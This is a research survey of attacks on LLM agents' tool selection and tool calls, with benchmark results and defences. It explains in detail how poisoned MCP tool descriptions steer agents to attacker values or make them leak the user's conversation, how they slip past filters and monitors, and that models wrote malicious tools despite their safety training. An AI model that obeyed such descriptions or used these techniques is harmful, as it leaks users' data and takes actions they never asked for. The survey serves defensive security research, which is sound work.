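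The checks in step 4 seem to provide most of the security. When the researchers kept the checks but removed the two lists, the ASR on GPT-4o was still 2.1%. But the agent completed only 55.7% of tasks without an attack and 26.8% under attack, compared with 72.2% and 58.8% for the full system. The lists mainly let the agent keep working after a check blocks a call.

It is also unclear how complete the isolation was in the tests. The paper describes two separate queries to the planner, but the prompt in its appendix contains both lists and an instruction to choose from only one. With that prompt, the model would still read the poisoned description.

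Shi, Wang and colleagues also tried attacks tailored to Tool-Guard. The most successful one, which used an automated search to refine the poisoned descriptions, worked in two of 97 tasks. They tested these attacks only on GPT-4o mini, where even without a defence the original attack succeeded much less often than on GPT-4o (10.3% against 43.3%).

An attacker might still get past these checks. The first check accepts tools that gather information the task needs, which is how the companion tools in *Les Dissonances* are described. A companion that is described as looking up a stock symbol, and takes only the company's name as input, would probably pass both checks. The second check accepts any value that appeared in an earlier tool result, so an attacker who controls both a description and a tool's output might first plant the address in that output. The tests of Tool-Guard didn't include either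 case.

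## What can go wrong when the chosen tool is called?

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a project report, and the agent picks a tool that reads files. Three things can then go wrong. The agent may pass the wrong value, such as the location of the user's private login key instead of the location of the report. It may pass the right location but add the user's whole conversation in another argument. Or the call may be correct, but the tool's code copies the user's passwords when it runs.

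In each case, the agent must first choose the attacker's tool. The defences differ because a wrong value or a leaked conversation is visible in the call itself, while harmful code is not.

### How GRAFT changes an argument

*Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai et al., November 2026) presents GRAFT, an attack that edits the description of the tool the agent is going to call. It leaves the argument list and the code unchanged, so a scan of the code finds nothing. The attack succeeds only if the agent calls that tool with the attacker's value.

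GRAFT starts from a normal description and works in four steps:

1. A language model invents requests that the tool could serve, because the attacker can't see real ones.
2. GRAFT prepares seven versions of the description, six of which add harmless text about the targeted argument.
3. In each version, it finds the five words most closely tied to that argument by grammar and meaning. A language model rewrites these places so that the attacker's value looks like part of the documentation.
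4. An agent tries the invented requests. If it picks another tool, keeps the user's value or gets the attacker's value slightly wrong, the language model revises the text to fix that particular problem.

The finished description of a file reader might give the folder with the user's login keys as the tool's standard location. Preparing one successful description took about 1,200 model calls and cost a few US cents.

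On 16 tasks from Zhang and colleagues' MSB, GRAFT had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 95.32% across eight models. Removing every description flagged by any of five filters did not change the rate. Two of the eight models were specially trained to resist prompt injection, and GRAFT succeeded on all 16 tasks with both.

The MSB tasks favour the attacker, though, because there is no value from the user to overwrite. The agent makes a call the user needs but adds the attacker's value in an out-of-scope argument, which is one the user's task doesn't require. There are also only 16 tasks, so a single task changes a model's rate by more than six percentage points.

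GRAFT did worse when users stated the value themselves. The next table gives average ASRs in percent for the six models without special training, counting only attacks that got past all five filters. MCP-SafetyBench is another set of tests based on real MCP servers.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Request states the value? | GRAFT | Best rival attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSB | 16 | no | 93.8 | 71.9 |
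| MCP-SafetyBench | 18 | no | 81.5 | 63.9 |
| MCPTox | 75 | yes | 63.8 | 38.0 |

On GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 model from OpenAI, GRAFT's rates were 100%, 77.8% and 62.7%.

### Why filters miss the edited descriptions

Length limits weaken some older attacks. CTH, for example, fell from 81.2% to 31% on MSB when its descriptions had to be short. GRAFT's descriptions average only 70 tokens, well below OpenAI's limit of 1,024 characters (about 250 tokens) and the 500 characters (about 125 tokens) that security guidance for Chrome developers recommends. They are still much longer than the honest descriptions in the study (median about eight tokens), but a limit low enough to stop GRAFT would also rule out many useful descriptions.

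Other filters look for directive language, such as "must" or "always". GRAFT's descriptions contain about 12 descriptive statements for every directive, compared with at most four in rival attacks. At least one of the five filters flagged 18.7% of GRAFT's descriptions on MCPTox, but none flagged any on the other two benchmarks. Stricter filtering is difficult because honest descriptions are often worded as instructions too, for example to execute a database command. A sixth detector, DataSentinel, flagged at least 85% of the honest descriptions, so Dai and colleagues left it out.

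Checking the finished call didn't solve the problem either. A defence called Firewall uses a language model to remove unnecessary or sensitive data from arguments before the tool runs. When an older attack ordered the agent to use the login-key folder, Firewall restored the user's file. When GRAFT presented using the same folder as the tool's documented behaviour, Firewall left the folder in the arguments. With the five filters, Firewall and two other defences running, GRAFT still succeeded on Qwen3.8-27B in 81.2% of MSB tasks (down from 93.8%) and 50.7% of MCPTox tasks (down from 88.0%).

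Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B specifically against GRAFT, using pairs of correct and manipulated tool calls, as SecAlign uses pairs of answers. The training reduced GRAFT's ASR from 84.4% to 37.8%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy in choosing tools from 93.3% to 78.0%. The model's general knowledge was unaffected.

### Rules for arguments

Ordinary program code can check an argument however persuasive the description is. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes fixed limits that block file paths leading to login keys or cloud credentials, text that looks like a password or access key, and any text argument longer than 10,000 characters. The first limit would stop the file reader from opening the login key. But code can't use a fixed list to check whether a payment is going to the right person.

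Progent, described in the previous section, bases its rules on the user's request, so if the user asks to email Alice, a rule can limit emails to her address. In Shi and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o and poisoned tool outputs, rules written from the request alone lowered the ASR on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. With later updates to the rules, the ASR on a second benchmark, ASB, fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

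Such rules are weaker when the request leaves out the value they need to check the call against. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the open model Gemma 4 26B both to run the agent and to write the rules. All 16 attacks that still succeeded involved requests that didn't name the recipient's account, such as one to pay a bill like last month's, so Progent had no account number to check the payment against.

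NOMOS takes its rules from an organisation's written policy instead. For these tasks, the policy allows payments only to people the user has named or has paid before. The table shows the results in percent.

| Defence | ASR | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 79.2 | 64.9 |
| Progent | 5.6 | 62.5 | 52.1 |
| NOMOS | 0.0 | 70.8 | 67.4 |

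NOMOS blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but it also refused a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. In eight of 288 tests, the agent made the payment the attacker had requested, which the policy allowed because the user had paid the recipient before. The two defences differed in how many tasks the agent completed without an attack, but with only 16 user tasks, this difference could be due to chance.

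Both systems are older than GRAFT, and these tests placed the attacks in tool outputs. A rule that allows only the file the user named should block many of the MCPTox attacks. It would help less on MSB, where the requests don't state the value and GRAFT did best.

Some newer defences examine what an argument means. *AgentVisor* (2026) checks whether arguments match the people and targets the user named. *ARGUS* (2026) traces each argument to the text that supports it, then checks whether the action goes beyond the user's task. If a language model makes these judgements, GRAFT descriptions might mislead it as they misled Firewall.

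Asking the user for confirmation is another option. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the updates to Progent's rules needed approval. However, Shi and colleagues simulated a user who approves everything, so their results don't show whether real people would notice a bad request. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends storing a fingerprint of each tool description and asking the user to approve any change. Like code signing, the fingerprint reveals later changes but doesn't detect a tool that was malicious from the start.

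### Arguments that carry private data

A tool's code normally can't read the user's prompt or conversation unless the agent passes them as arguments. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) showed how to make an agent pass them. Its malicious tools are described as the natural starting point for any request of a certain kind, and as needing the full context to work properly. A weather tool needs only a place and a date, for example, but its description might claim that the whole conversation makes the forecast more accurate.

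A small language model, Qwen3-8B, writes each tool's name and description. Jia and colleagues trained it by trial and error on 800 simulated users, with the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_{\text{sim}} + r_{\text{len}}) & \text{if the agent chooses the tool} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_{\text{sim}}$ measures how closely the text passed to the tool matches the private context word for word, and $r_{\text{len}}$ measures how similar they are in length. A tool scores about 1 if the agent chooses it but passes it no context, and 2 if it receives a perfect copy.

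The experiments covered three kinds of context: the user's current prompt, the earlier conversation and the list of installed tools. In the table, "chosen" is the percentage of simulated users whose agent called the malicious tool. The other columns cover only those users. A match of 1 means the agent passed an exact copy.

| Agent's model | Prompt: chosen | Prompt: match | Conversation: chosen | Conversation: match | Tool list: chosen | Tool names passed (%) |
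|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (used in training) | 92 | 0.99 | 89 | 0.85 | 86 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82 | 1.00 | 77 | 0.83 | 70 | 83 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 71 | 0.99 | 70 | 0.96 | 60 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 63 | 0.94 | 66 | 0.71 | 60 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60 | 0.98 | 65 | 0.90 | 56 | 87 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81 | 0.91 | 65 | 0.94 | 66 | 92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71 | 0.95 | 67 | 0.91 | 85 | 84 |

Agents that chose the tool usually gave the attacker most of what the attacker wanted. Across all users, including those whose agents didn't choose the tool, GPT-5.1 leaked about 71% of the names of all installed tools (0.85 × 0.84).

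Getting a malicious tool selected isn't enough to cause a leak of this size. Jia and colleagues adapted ToolHijacker to the same task on Qwen3-8B. In the tool-list test, the agent chose ToolHijacker's tool for 69% of users but passed it only 29% of the names, compared with 65% for ContextLeak.

The attack was less successful on a real product. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 20 tools available, chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 trials. In those trials, the match with the private context was 0.77. The lower selection rate could be due to the model, Claude Code itself or the longer tool list, since the simulated users in training had only three to five honest tools.

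### Can an agent keep its context private?

Four detectors missed 97% to 100% of ContextLeak's tool descriptions. One of them, DataSentinel, flagged at most 1% of benign tools in this test, but Dai and colleagues found that it flagged nearly all benign tools in theirs. Its false-alarm rate evidently depends heavily on the test set-up.

Training against prompt injection had mixed results. On Llama 3 8B, StruQ lowered the share of users whose agent chose the prompt-stealing tool from 43% to 8%, and SecAlign lowered it to 10%. Jia and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models becoming worse at using tools. But the rate of correct tool choices only fell from 18% to 15% with StruQ and 17% with SecAlign, too little to explain the drop in successful attacks. The quality of tool arguments fell more clearly, from 3.55 out of 10 to 2.83 and 2.57. A model that picks the right tool less than a fifth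 of the time is a poor test of either defence. Meta-SecAlign, a newer version of SecAlign, gave almost no protection (42%).

File permissions don't prevent these leaks, because the agent sends the data to the tool. Checking arguments could prevent them, but some tools need private context. For example, a translation tool needs the text it translates, while a weather tool doesn't need the conversation. A rule specifying what each tool may receive would work better than a general ban on private data. The 10,000-character limit in *Causality Laundering* would let most prompts through.

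### Harmful code in the tool itself

A malicious tool can also do harm when the agent calls it correctly. According to *MalTool* (February 2026), a tool that runs on the user's device normally inherits the agent's access to files, which may include its long-term memory, private documents and stored passwords. The paper lists 13 malicious behaviours and groups them by the type of harm:

| Type of harm | What the tool's code does |
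|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality | Sends its arguments to the attacker; saves them for later theft; sends out the agent's files; searches for credentials; misuses credentials |
| Loss of integrity | Plants records in the agent's memory; deletes files; deletes database records; downloads a malicious program |
| Loss of availability | Overloads the main processor; overloads the graphics processor; delays its response; encrypts files |

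To test for each behaviour, the researchers run the tool in a controlled environment and look for a specific effect, such as a private file arriving at a test server or a response that takes more than 60 seconds. Some of these effects are ambiguous outside that environment, because a legitimate tool can also be slow or use a lot of computing power.

The researchers had language models write 1,300 malicious tools, 100 for each of 13 behaviours. They also hid malicious code in 5,727 real tools, and all 130 that they checked by hand still worked normally. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote malicious tools despite their safety training, at a cost of two to three US cents per tool.

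### What code scanners detect

*MalTool* tested six scanners. VirusTotal combines many antivirus programs, and Bandit and Semgrep look for risky patterns in code. The scanners from Tencent, Cisco and AntGroup are designed for agent tools and use language models. The table gives overall percentages, which combine the paper's separate results for each behaviour and type of tool. The last column covers 1,147 code repositories of real tools that the researchers treated as honest.

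| Scanner | Purely malicious tools missed | Hidden malicious code missed | Honest repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100 | 99.7 | 0 |
| Bandit | 41 | 14 | 63 |
| Semgrep | 99 | 57 | 17 |
| Tencent | 59 | 63 | 38 |
| Cisco | 70 | 63 | 1 |
| AntGroup | 85 | 63 | 36 |
| Any of the six | 26 | 8 | 66 |

Bandit seems to detect hidden code well, but it also flags most harmless repositories, so its warnings are weak evidence of malicious code. Cisco's scanner rarely raises false alarms. It caught at least 93% of the purely malicious tools that sent data to the attacker, misused credentials or downloaded programs, but almost none of those that overloaded a processor or encrypted files.

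False alarms matter because malicious tools are probably rare. If ten of 1,000 repositories contained hidden malicious code, all six scanners together would find about nine of them but also flag about 650 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner alone would find about four and flag six harmless ones. A registry could review ten flagged repositories by hand much more easily than 660.

Non-malicious tools can also contain security flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) discusses recurring flaws in MCP servers, such as path traversal, in which a crafted file path gives access to files outside the permitted folder. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) notes that a harmless-looking request can trigger such a flaw through a single argument. Its defence, SPELLSMITH, adds security guidance to tool descriptions and has the model reconsider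 each call before it reaches the vulnerable code. Strict input checks in the tool would be more reliable because they don't depend on the model.

### Sandboxing and least privilege

A sandbox runs a tool in a restricted environment. If it blocked access to the agent's memory and passwords, malicious code couldn't steal, delete or encrypt them, and limits on computing time would contain the overload attacks. But a weather tool needs internet access, so a malicious one could still send the attacker any private data the agent gave it. *MalTool* tested scanners rather than sandboxes, so it doesn't show how well sandboxing would work. It also warns that loose restrictions leave users exposed, while tight ones can break legitimate tools.

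Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) notes that agents by default can instead call any tool at any time, with full access to all data. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) attributes attacks that spread across tools to the lack of isolation between them.

The model can't be relied on to limit its own use of privileges. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), attacks on four models succeeded on average 90.55% of the time when the agent decided step by step and 79.05% when it planned first.

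*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) enforces limits on the agent outside the model. It uses seL4, a small operating-system kernel, to confine the agent to a compartment connected only to the functions its task needs. In the paper's AgentDojo tests, the tools run outside that compartment. This design can restrain a misled agent, but containing a malicious tool would require putting the tool's code in a separate compartment.

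## How do attacks at the different stages compare?

Most studies of tool attacks cover one stage and use their own models, tasks and definition of success, so comparing their success rates can't show which stage is weakest. A few benchmarks test attacks at several stages under one protocol. The main one is MCP Security Bench (MSB) (Zhang et al., ICLR 2026).

### Twelve attacks in one benchmark

MSB has 65 user tasks in ten fields, such as travel planning and academic search. Zhang and colleagues took 304 working tools from the Smithery registry and altered some of them to make 405 malicious ones. They combined tasks, malicious tools and attackers' goals into 2,000 test cases. The agents run real tools, and most attacks count as successful only if they have a particular effect, such as changing a phone number in a file.

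Two of the attacks target tool selection. In one, the malicious tool has a legitimate tool's name with a version number added. In the other, it has the legitimate tool's description, preceded by a sentence that calls it the best tool in the world. Either attack succeeds only if the malicious tool is chosen and then completes a second attack, for example by returning a false error message.

The table groups the results by stage. It gives attack success rates (ASRs) in percent, first averaged over all ten models and then for four of them.

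| Stage | Attack | Average | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Similar name, then false error | 14.6 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| Selection | Promotion, then false error | 30.4 | 1.3 | 35.0 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| Selection | Promotion, then impersonated user | 32.4 | 0.0 | 18.8 | 37.5 | 53.8 |
| Selection | Promotion, then extra argument | 42.5 | 86.3 | 25.0 | 55.0 | 5.0 |
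| Planning | Instruction in description | 20.2 | 48.9 | 66.9 | 18.4 | 2.6 |
| Invocation | Extra argument | 76.5 | 98.8 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| Response | Impersonated user | 45.7 | 0.3 | 46.9 | 65.6 | 91.8 |
| Response | False error | 39.2 | 1.3 | 65.9 | 85.3 | 64.9 |
| Response | Poisoned file | 20.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 75.0 | 40.0 |
| Mixed | Description and impersonated user | 56.1 | 55.1 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 95.4 |
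| Mixed | Description and false error | 52.9 | 49.2 | 69.2 | 77.4 | 95.4 |
| Mixed | Redirection, then extra argument | 53.8 | 75.0 | 87.5 | 76.3 | 93.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents are least secure at invocation. Their evidence is weak because it comes from a single attack with a mild goal. The malicious tool had an unnecessary argument for the name of the agent's language model, and the attack succeeded if the agent filled it in. Most of the other attacks succeeded only if the agent did something more serious, such as ending a process or writing the attacker's login key to a file. GRAFT, which can point an agent to the user's login keys, is better evidence that invocation is vulnerable.

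The 20% figure for poisoned files is probably too low. Five of the ten models never followed the planted instruction, but they also completed at most 10% of the user tasks in that test, so they may rarely have read the file. The other five followed it in 15% to 75% of cases.

Attacks that gave the same malicious instruction in both the description and the response succeeded more often than either attack alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two reinforce each other, but having two separate chances would be enough to explain the averages. If the description works with probability $a$ and the response with probability $b$, and the two are independent, at least one of them works with probability

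$$1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

This formula's predictions average 60% across the ten models for the combination with an impersonated user and 52% for the one with a false error. The measured averages were 56% and 53%. The predictions were less accurate for individual models. For example, the combination with a false error succeeded against GPT-4o mini in 95% of cases, while the formula predicts 66%.

Combined attacks in which one step depends on another did worse than the final step alone. For example, a promoted tool can return a false error only if the agent first chooses it.

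### How often did agents choose the malicious tool?

MSB's results don't include a separate rate for being chosen, but they allow a rough estimate. When Zhang and colleagues tested false errors alone, they gave the agent no honest tool for the task, and 39.21% of attacks succeeded. When an honest version was available and the malicious one was promoted, 30.38% succeeded. If the agent was equally likely to obey the error in both tests, then

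$$P(\text{chosen}) \approx \frac{30.38}{39.21} \approx 0.77$$

The same calculation gives 71% for promoted tools that impersonated the user, 56% for those with an extra argument, and only 37% for those with a similar name. A selector with no preference between two equivalent tools would choose each about half the time, so the added version number may have made the malicious tool less likely to be chosen.

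These estimates are crude because the tests with and without an honest tool used different numbers of cases. For Qwen3 30B, one of the ratios is about 160%, which is impossible for a probability.

GPT-5's results show most clearly why how often a tool is chosen and how often it causes harm should be measured separately. With the same promotional sentence, the attack succeeded in 86.3% of cases when the tool requested an extra argument, but in almost none when it returned a harmful instruction. GPT-5 probably chose the promoted tool often in all three tests, but ignored the harmful instruction when the tool returned one. In the false-error test, GPT-5 still called the necessary legitimate tools in 81% of the user tasks.

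### Are stronger models more vulnerable?

Zhang and colleagues combine usefulness and safety in a measure called Net Resilient Performance (NRP):

$$\text{NRP} = \text{PUA} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

PUA (performance under attack) is the share of user tasks that the agent completes while under attack. GPT-5 completed 84.3% of tasks and had an average ASR of 37.2%, which gives an NRP of about 53%, the highest of the ten models. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed slightly more tasks (86.4%), but its higher ASR of 60.9% reduced its NRP to 33.7%.

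NRP can differ from the share of tasks that an agent completes safely. In the extra-argument test, Llama 3.1 8B completed 46.25% of tasks and the attack also succeeded in 46.25% of cases, so the model's NRP was 24.9%. But these were probably the same cases, since the call that did the user's task also filled in the argument. If so, the agent completed no tasks safely. Another problem is that, in the overall scores, ASR covers all twelve attacks but PUA covers only the eight in which the agent could still complete the task.

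Across the ten models, those that completed more tasks were generally more vulnerable (the correlation between PUA and ASR is about 0.81). As with AgentDojo, one reason is probably that weak models often fail at the attacker's task too. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 8B's task completion rose from 51% to 65%, and its ASR rose from 47% to 57%.

GPT-5 is an exception. It completed the second-largest share of tasks, but five of the other models had a higher ASR. GPT-4o mini, an older and much less capable model, was the second most vulnerable. GPT-5 followed instructions in tool descriptions far more often than GPT-4o mini (48.9% compared with 2.6%), but almost never followed instructions from a tool that impersonated the user (0.3%, compared with 91.8% for GPT-4o mini).

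This may be because OpenAI trained GPT-5 to distrust tool outputs but not the system prompt, where MSB puts tool descriptions. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a single ranking of models by vulnerability doesn't show at which stage each model is easiest to attack.

### Two other benchmarks

*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 245 cases with real MCP servers, covering 20 types of attack in five fields, including financial analysis and web search. *MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested finished products instead of bare models: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and the coding agent Cursor. It ran each of 17 attacks 15 times on every product the attack applied to.

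The next table compares similar attacks from the three benchmarks. The figures are ASRs in percent. Those for MSB and MCP-SafetyBench are averages over the models, and those for MCPSecBench are for Claude Desktop, OpenAI and Cursor, in that order.

| Attack | MSB | MCP-SafetyBench | MCPSecBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool with a similar name | 14.6 (with harmful act) | 50.2 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Promotional description | 30.4 to 42.5 (with second attack) | 47.6 | not tested |
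| Description that changes the agent's other actions | 20.2 | 33.0 | 20.0 / 53.3 / 6.7 |
| Instruction returned by a malicious tool | 39.2 to 45.7 | 42.3 | not tested separately |
| Instruction in a file | 20.0 | not tested separately | 33.3 / 0 / 26.7 |

Instructions returned by a malicious tool succeeded in roughly 40% of cases in both MSB and MCP-SafetyBench. In all three benchmarks, every model or product was vulnerable to at least one attack. Their results differ most for attacks that use similar tool names, partly because MSB also requires a harmful act for an attack to count as successful.

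The 100% success rate in MCPSecBench should also be treated with caution. Yang and colleagues write that Cursor appeared to choose at random between tools with similar names, which is hard to reconcile with 15 successes in 15 trials. Fifteen trials of one scenario are also weak evidence about other tools. The low rates for instructions in a file are just as misleading. All three products tried to carry out the instruction, and many attempts failed only because the file path was wrong. On OpenAI's platform, the attack never succeeded, even though the agent never refused it.

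Some of the highest success rates in these benchmarks are for attacks outside the four stages. In Zong and colleagues' tests, attacks on the host succeeded 81.9% of the time on average. These attacks can change the user's request or other messages before the model receives them, so even a model that is good at detecting attacks may find no sign of one. In MCPSecBench, the two attacks on the connection between agent and server succeeded every time.

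MCP-SafetyBench also supports MSB's finding that stronger models are more vulnerable, but its evidence is weaker. Models that completed more tasks tended to resist attacks less often (a correlation of -0.57), but even the best model completed only 21% of the tasks, and reasoning models were no more vulnerable than others.

Zong and colleagues also added a safety warning to the user's requests, and its effect depended on the stage. It reduced the ASR by 21.5 percentage points for requests to run harmful code, but raised it by 9.4 points for similar tool names and 7.3 points for promotional descriptions. In the warning, they told the model to look for dangerous commands and suspicious calls, but a call to a tool with a plausible name doesn't look like either.

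### What counts as a success?

ToolHijacker's 88.2% on GPT-4o can't be compared with AgentDojo's 47.7% on the same model, because ToolHijacker's tests stop before any harm takes place.

*MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent leaks protected data or performs an unauthorised action, and the record of its tool calls connects this to the attacker's input. In 2,579 runs on four GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, poisoned tool entries succeeded in 22.6% of cases, malicious servers in 34.5% and instructions hidden in images in 38.7%. The rate for poisoned entries is close to MSB's 20.2% for injected descriptions.

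Hao and Tan also found that attacks with several parts succeeded less often than simple ones (27.3% against 36.5%). They suggest that the extra steps give an attack more chances to fail, which fits MSB's results for promoted tools.

Poor grading can count attacks as successful when they weren't. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) report this problem in their own study of MCP attacks. If a tool entry was poisoned, their grading program could count a run as a successful attack even when the agent had only done what the user asked. After they corrected this, 58 supposed attacks or attempted attacks were found to be ordinary completed tasks. Three leaks of protected data and one case of unauthorised forwarding remained.

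The study was also much smaller than it looked, because its 10,200 runs contained only 180 different requests to the models, and repeating a request always gave the same result.

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) is a benchmark that uses the newer models GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It avoids ranking results from experiments with different denominators. Comparisons between the stages of tool use need the same caution, because a rate per request, a rate per tool call and a rate per chosen tool measure different things.

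### From a published tool to a harmed user

The calculation for ToolHijacker ended when the selector chose the tool. A fourth factor is needed to estimate harm:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{in pool}) \times P(\text{shortlisted}) \times P(\text{chosen}) \times P(\text{harmful act})$$

Each factor after the first is conditional on the previous step succeeding. Suppose users make 100,000 requests for current exchange rates, and an attacker has published a promoted tool that returns false errors.

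| Step | Chance | Basis | Requests remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is in the agent's pool | 1% | Assumption | 1,000 |
| The retriever shortlists it | 96% | ToolHijacker on ToolBench | 960 |
| The selector chooses it | 75% | Rough estimate from MSB | 720 |
| The agent obeys the false error | 40% | MSB average | 288 |

The attack harms users in about 0.3% of requests, even though the selector chooses the attacker's tool three times out of four when it can. If every agent searched an open registry that contained the tool, the selector could choose it in nearly every request, and the number of harmful acts would rise from 288 to 28,800. In the original case, GPT-5's rate of 1.3% for false errors would reduce the number from 288 to about nine.

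The result also depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker only wants to collect users' requests or earn money from calls, the attack succeeds once the agent calls the tool, so the relevant number is 720. When the goal is money, the user may lose only the price of the call.

An attacker who poisons a web page doesn't need to get a tool into anyone's pool. Suppose one request in 1,000 leads an agent to read the page through a legitimate tool, and the agent follows the attacker's instructions 20% of the time, as in MSB's test with poisoned files. The page would then cause 20 harmful acts per 100,000 requests. If one request in 50 led to the page, it would cause 400, more than the malicious tool. The comparison therefore depends mainly on how often agents encounter the attacker's text, which none of these benchmarks measures.

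### Access, reach, persistence and visibility

| Stage | What the attacker needs | Who is exposed | How long it lasts | What the user may notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | A tool entry in the agent's context | Users whose agents load the entry, even for other tasks | Until someone removes or corrects the entry | An unexpected call to an honest tool |
| Selection | An entry in the pool that suits a certain kind of request | Users who make that kind of request | Until someone removes the entry or the ranking changes | An unfamiliar tool name, though the task may succeed |
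| Invocation | Control of the chosen tool's entry or code | Users of that tool | Until someone removes or repairs the tool | A wrong value in the call; harmful code may leave no sign there |
| Response | Text in content that an honest tool reads, or control of a tool | Users whose agents read the response | Often one task, but longer if the text stays online or enters the agent's memory | A false answer or an unexpected further call |

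Attacks through tool responses are the easiest to start, because anyone can send an email or post a review. They can also target one person, whereas a malicious tool published in a registry can affect anyone whose request matches it. A public web page can reach as many people as a tool in a registry, but only if their agents retrieve the page.

A tool's response can also affect tools on other servers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark that ran 847 attack scenarios on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Attacks that spread between servers succeeded in 61.3% of cases with MCP and 19.7% with other tool connections. For ordinary indirect injection, the difference was smaller (47.8% against 31.2%). The benchmark's published results don't include an attack on selection.

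A modest success rate can become more serious when a malicious tool stays in an agent's pool. In the exchange-rate example, the agent has a 28.8% chance of causing harm each time it handles such a request (0.96 × 0.75 × 0.40). After five requests, the chance of at least one harmful act would be about 82% if the requests were independent. In practice it may be lower, because an agent that resists the attack once will probably resist it again.

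An attacker can also get a harmless tool into the pool and add malicious behaviour after the user has come to trust it. Inspecting the tool at installation would not reveal this attack, known as a rug pull. Yang and colleagues found that it succeeded in 93% of trials on Claude Desktop and Cursor and 73% on OpenAI's platform.

The attacks that work most often can be the easiest to notice, because the agent often fails to complete the user's task. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* reports tests on agents running on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a malicious script on a web page replaced a legitimate tool with one of the same name, the agents used the malicious tool in 94% to 100% of runs but completed only 17% or 18% of the user tasks. When the script instead added a malicious tool and described it as a required step, the agents used it in 59% of runs and completed 81% of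 the tasks.

This difference is partly because the researchers built replacement tools that usually stopped the work at the first step. A replacement that also did the original tool's job would be much harder to notice. In a separate test, replacement always worked if the script acted before the agent started and never worked if it acted later.

Zong and colleagues found a similar pattern across their 20 attack types. Attacks designed to disrupt the user's task succeeded in 49.1% of cases on average, compared with 32.1% for attacks designed to go unnoticed.

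### Known incidents

The full effects of the few documented cases relevant to agents' tools are mostly unknown, so assigning these cases to a stage is easier than measuring their effects.

- **Entry into the pool.** The npm worm of September 2025 attacked ordinary software, but the same method could turn a trusted tool into a malicious one without any change to its description.
- **Planning.** The user reports of poisoned descriptions in Smithery and Glama, which Shen and colleagues mention, belong here.
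- **Invocation.** The closest case is the software flaw that let malicious servers run commands on users' machines. Yang and colleagues tested a real flaw of this kind in mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to remote servers, and the attack worked in every trial. The malicious server exploits the connecting software, so the agent doesn't have to prefer a particular tool.
- **Response.** The coding assistant that leaked private data had read the malicious GitHub files through a legitimate tool.

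Hao and Tan also cite the compromise of an agent called ClawdBot, which they attribute to routine mistakes in connecting it to other systems.

None of these incidents is known to have relied on manipulated tool selection. The evidence that attackers can manipulate selection comes from experiments. Real cases could have gone unnoticed, since a log that records only the chosen tool doesn't show why the model chose it. To find out why, an investigator would also need the shortlist of tools and the exact descriptions that the model read at the time.

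## Which defences protect tool selection?

Most defences against prompt injection try to stop a model from obeying instructions in text that it should treat as data. But an attacker who only wants the model to choose a particular tool may not need an instruction that conflicts with the user's request. For example, if the user asks for an exchange rate, the attacker can describe the tool as one that provides exchange rates.

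### Defences borrowed from prompt injection

Shi and colleagues tested five such defences against ToolHijacker. Two of them, StruQ and SecAlign, train the model to ignore instructions in outside data, and the tests used models that each method's developers had released. Each dataset had seven target tasks, with 100 requests each. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) in percent. The tree search is the version of ToolHijacker that works without gradients.

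| Defence | MetaTool, tree search | MetaTool, gradients | ToolBench, tree search | ToolBench, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 99.71 | 98.29 | 92.71 | 95.14 |
| SecAlign | 96.71 | 88.71 | 90.43 | 87.43 |

On ToolBench, the retriever shortlisted the tree-search entries for 95.14% of requests. When an entry was shortlisted, the StruQ model chose it about 97% of the time (92.71 / 95.14) and the SecAlign model about 95%.

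The other three defences are detectors that inspect a tool entry before the selector reads it. Known-answer detection tells a model to repeat a secret phrase, then gives it the entry. If the model fails to repeat the phrase, something in the entry has probably interfered with the instruction. This method missed every malicious entry.

Perplexity detection flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It missed all the tree-search entries. A windowed version scores stretches of five or ten tokens separately, so that a long, normal description doesn't mask a few odd words. On MetaTool, this version missed 85.71% of the tree-search entries and 57.14% of the gradient entries.

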